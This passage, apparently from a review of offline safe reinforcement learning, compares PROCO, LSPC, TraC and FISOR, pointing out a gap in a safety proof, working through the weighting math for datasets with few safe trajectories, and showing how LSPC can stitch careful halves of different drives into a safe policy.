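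Adding PROCO halves LSPC's reward and cuts FISOR's by more than two thirds, although the original versions earned much of their reward through unsafe behaviour. On the four button-pressing tasks, FISOR with PROCO has normalized rewards between −0.03 and 0.08. To use PROCO, an operator would need a written description of every danger that matters and recorded states detailed enough for a program to detect those dangers.

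Xue and colleagues conclude from a theorem that adding PROCO never makes a policy less safe by underestimating hazards, however inaccurate the simulation. Their proof has a gap because they treat the hazard critic's asymmetric squared error as if it estimated a quantile. Replacing one positive number with another never changes whether a quantile is positive, but it can change the sign of the value that this error produces. With a weight of 0.9 on the lower side, hazards of −1 and 10 give a value of 0.1, which counts as infeasible, while hazards of −1 and 5 give −0.4, which counts as feasible. Simulated sequences can cause such a reduction by adding a milder hazard to a state that already had a severe one.

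The experiments also show that PROCO can reduce safety. Adding it to LSPC raised the normalized cost from 0.00 to 2.08 on the two-legged walker and from 2.19 to 5.86 on the one-legged hopper.

Xue and colleagues also tested FISOR with and without PROCO after putting back 10, 20, 50 or 100 percent of the unsafe data. Adding PROCO made FISOR much safer when unsafe data were scarce. With all of the unsafe data, FISOR alone earned more reward but also had a higher cost. PROCO is therefore most useful to the cautious operator, whose recordings are poorly suited to both TraC and LSPC.

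### Recordings with few safe trajectories

An operator with a badly behaved prototype may have few safe samples. Koirala and colleagues suggest that, with unlimited training, one could be enough for LSPC because its weights favour low-cost actions.

Even in a single state, the published settings rule this out. Suppose a state has 999 reckless records and one cautious record, and the reckless action has an estimated cost 10 higher. The cautious record gets the maximum weight of 200, and each reckless record gets a weight of about 0.95, so the cautious action makes up only 17 percent of the weighted data. More training steps would only make the decoder match that share more closely, because they don't change the weights.

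A higher cap or a larger $\lambda$ would let the single record dominate, but training would depend on one noisy estimate. If the cautious driver was only lucky, the decoder would learn to imitate a dangerous action.

TraC needs at least one trajectory that is safe as a whole, and in practice many more. If only one of 1,000 trajectories is safe, the group weights compensate by giving it 20 percent of the total weight when $\eta = 0.25$. But in states that trajectory doesn't visit, the policy learns only what to avoid. Training on undesirable trajectories alone worked badly in Gong and colleagues' ablation, so one safe trajectory would be a poor basis for a policy.

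LSPC has an advantage when complete safe trajectories are rare but safe steps are common. A drive of 1,000 steps with one long series of violations still contains hundreds of good decisions, and LSPC can give each a high weight. Koirala and colleagues note that unsafe trajectories often outnumber safe ones in the datasets they used. Neither they nor Gong and colleagues varied the share of safe trajectories, so we don't know how low it can get before either method begins to fail.

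### Combining parts of different trajectories

LSPC can also produce safe behaviour that no recorded trajectory shows from beginning to end. Suppose two drives pass through the same state halfway along a route, and the cost limit is 40.

| | First half | Second half | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 1 | careful, cost 0 | reckless, cost 50 | 50 |
| Drive 2 | reckless, cost 50 | careful, cost 0 | 50 |

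Suppose the data contains two recorded drives, one careful only in its first half and the other only in its second, and both exceed the cost limit. A policy that drives carefully in both halves would have no cost, but TraC can't learn it from these recordings. TraC labels both drives undesirable, so it trains the policy to avoid the careful halves as much as the reckless ones. BC-Safe imitates only drives within the limit, so it has no data to train on.

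LSPC estimates costs one step at a time with $Q_c = c + \gamma V_c(s')$, where $V_c(s')$ is estimated from the actions recorded in the next state across all drives. If each half of the drive is treated as a single action and the discount is left out, the recorded costs at the midpoint are 0 and 50, and the asymmetric error with $\xi = 0.7$ gives $V_c = 15$. At the start, the careful action has an estimated cost of $0 + 15 = 15$ and the reckless one $50 + 15 = 65$. The careful action gets the maximum weight in both halves and the reckless one gets almost none, so the decoder learns to drive carefully all the way.

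The estimate at the midpoint makes this possible. If the critic used the total cost that followed each recorded action, both first actions would have a cost of 50 and LSPC couldn't tell them apart. Instead, the critic draws on the actions of both drives, so its estimate for the careful first half is based on a better second half than the one that actually followed. The reward critic works the same way, so LSPC-O can also join high-reward parts of different trajectories.

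TraC would learn careful driving if the data included a third drive that was careful throughout, because that drive would be labeled desirable. TraC's policy can also switch between recorded trajectories by accident, since it chooses actions using only the current state. But its labels don't indicate that the start of one failed trajectory and the end of another would together make a good one.

Estimating costs step by step also avoids a problem with cloning short, safe segments. Such a segment can include a fast approach to an obstacle that the robot hits after the segment ends. LSPC's critic includes that collision in its cost estimate, so the approach gets a low weight if the data also show the robot slowing down in the same state.

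Combining trajectories works only if they pass through the same state, or through states similar enough for the network to treat them alike. Suppose drive 1 reaches the midpoint with overheated brakes and drive 2 with cool ones, but the recorded state doesn't include brake temperature. The critic will estimate costs as if the careful second half could follow either first half, although the first car may be unable to stop. TraC is less exposed to this error when it imitates a trajectory that someone completed. Joining many short parts also relies on many estimates in a row, and an error in one affects the estimated cost of everything before it.

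LSPC-S earned far more reward than BC-Safe on the driving tasks, which is consistent with this advantage but doesn't prove it. LSPC-S may have done better only because it had many more examples of safe steps. A direct test, which Koirala and colleagues did not run, would remove every trajectory within the cost limit from a dataset and train LSPC on the rest. Any safe policy LSPC learned would then have to come from parts of unsafe trajectories, while TraC would have no desirable trajectories to learn from.
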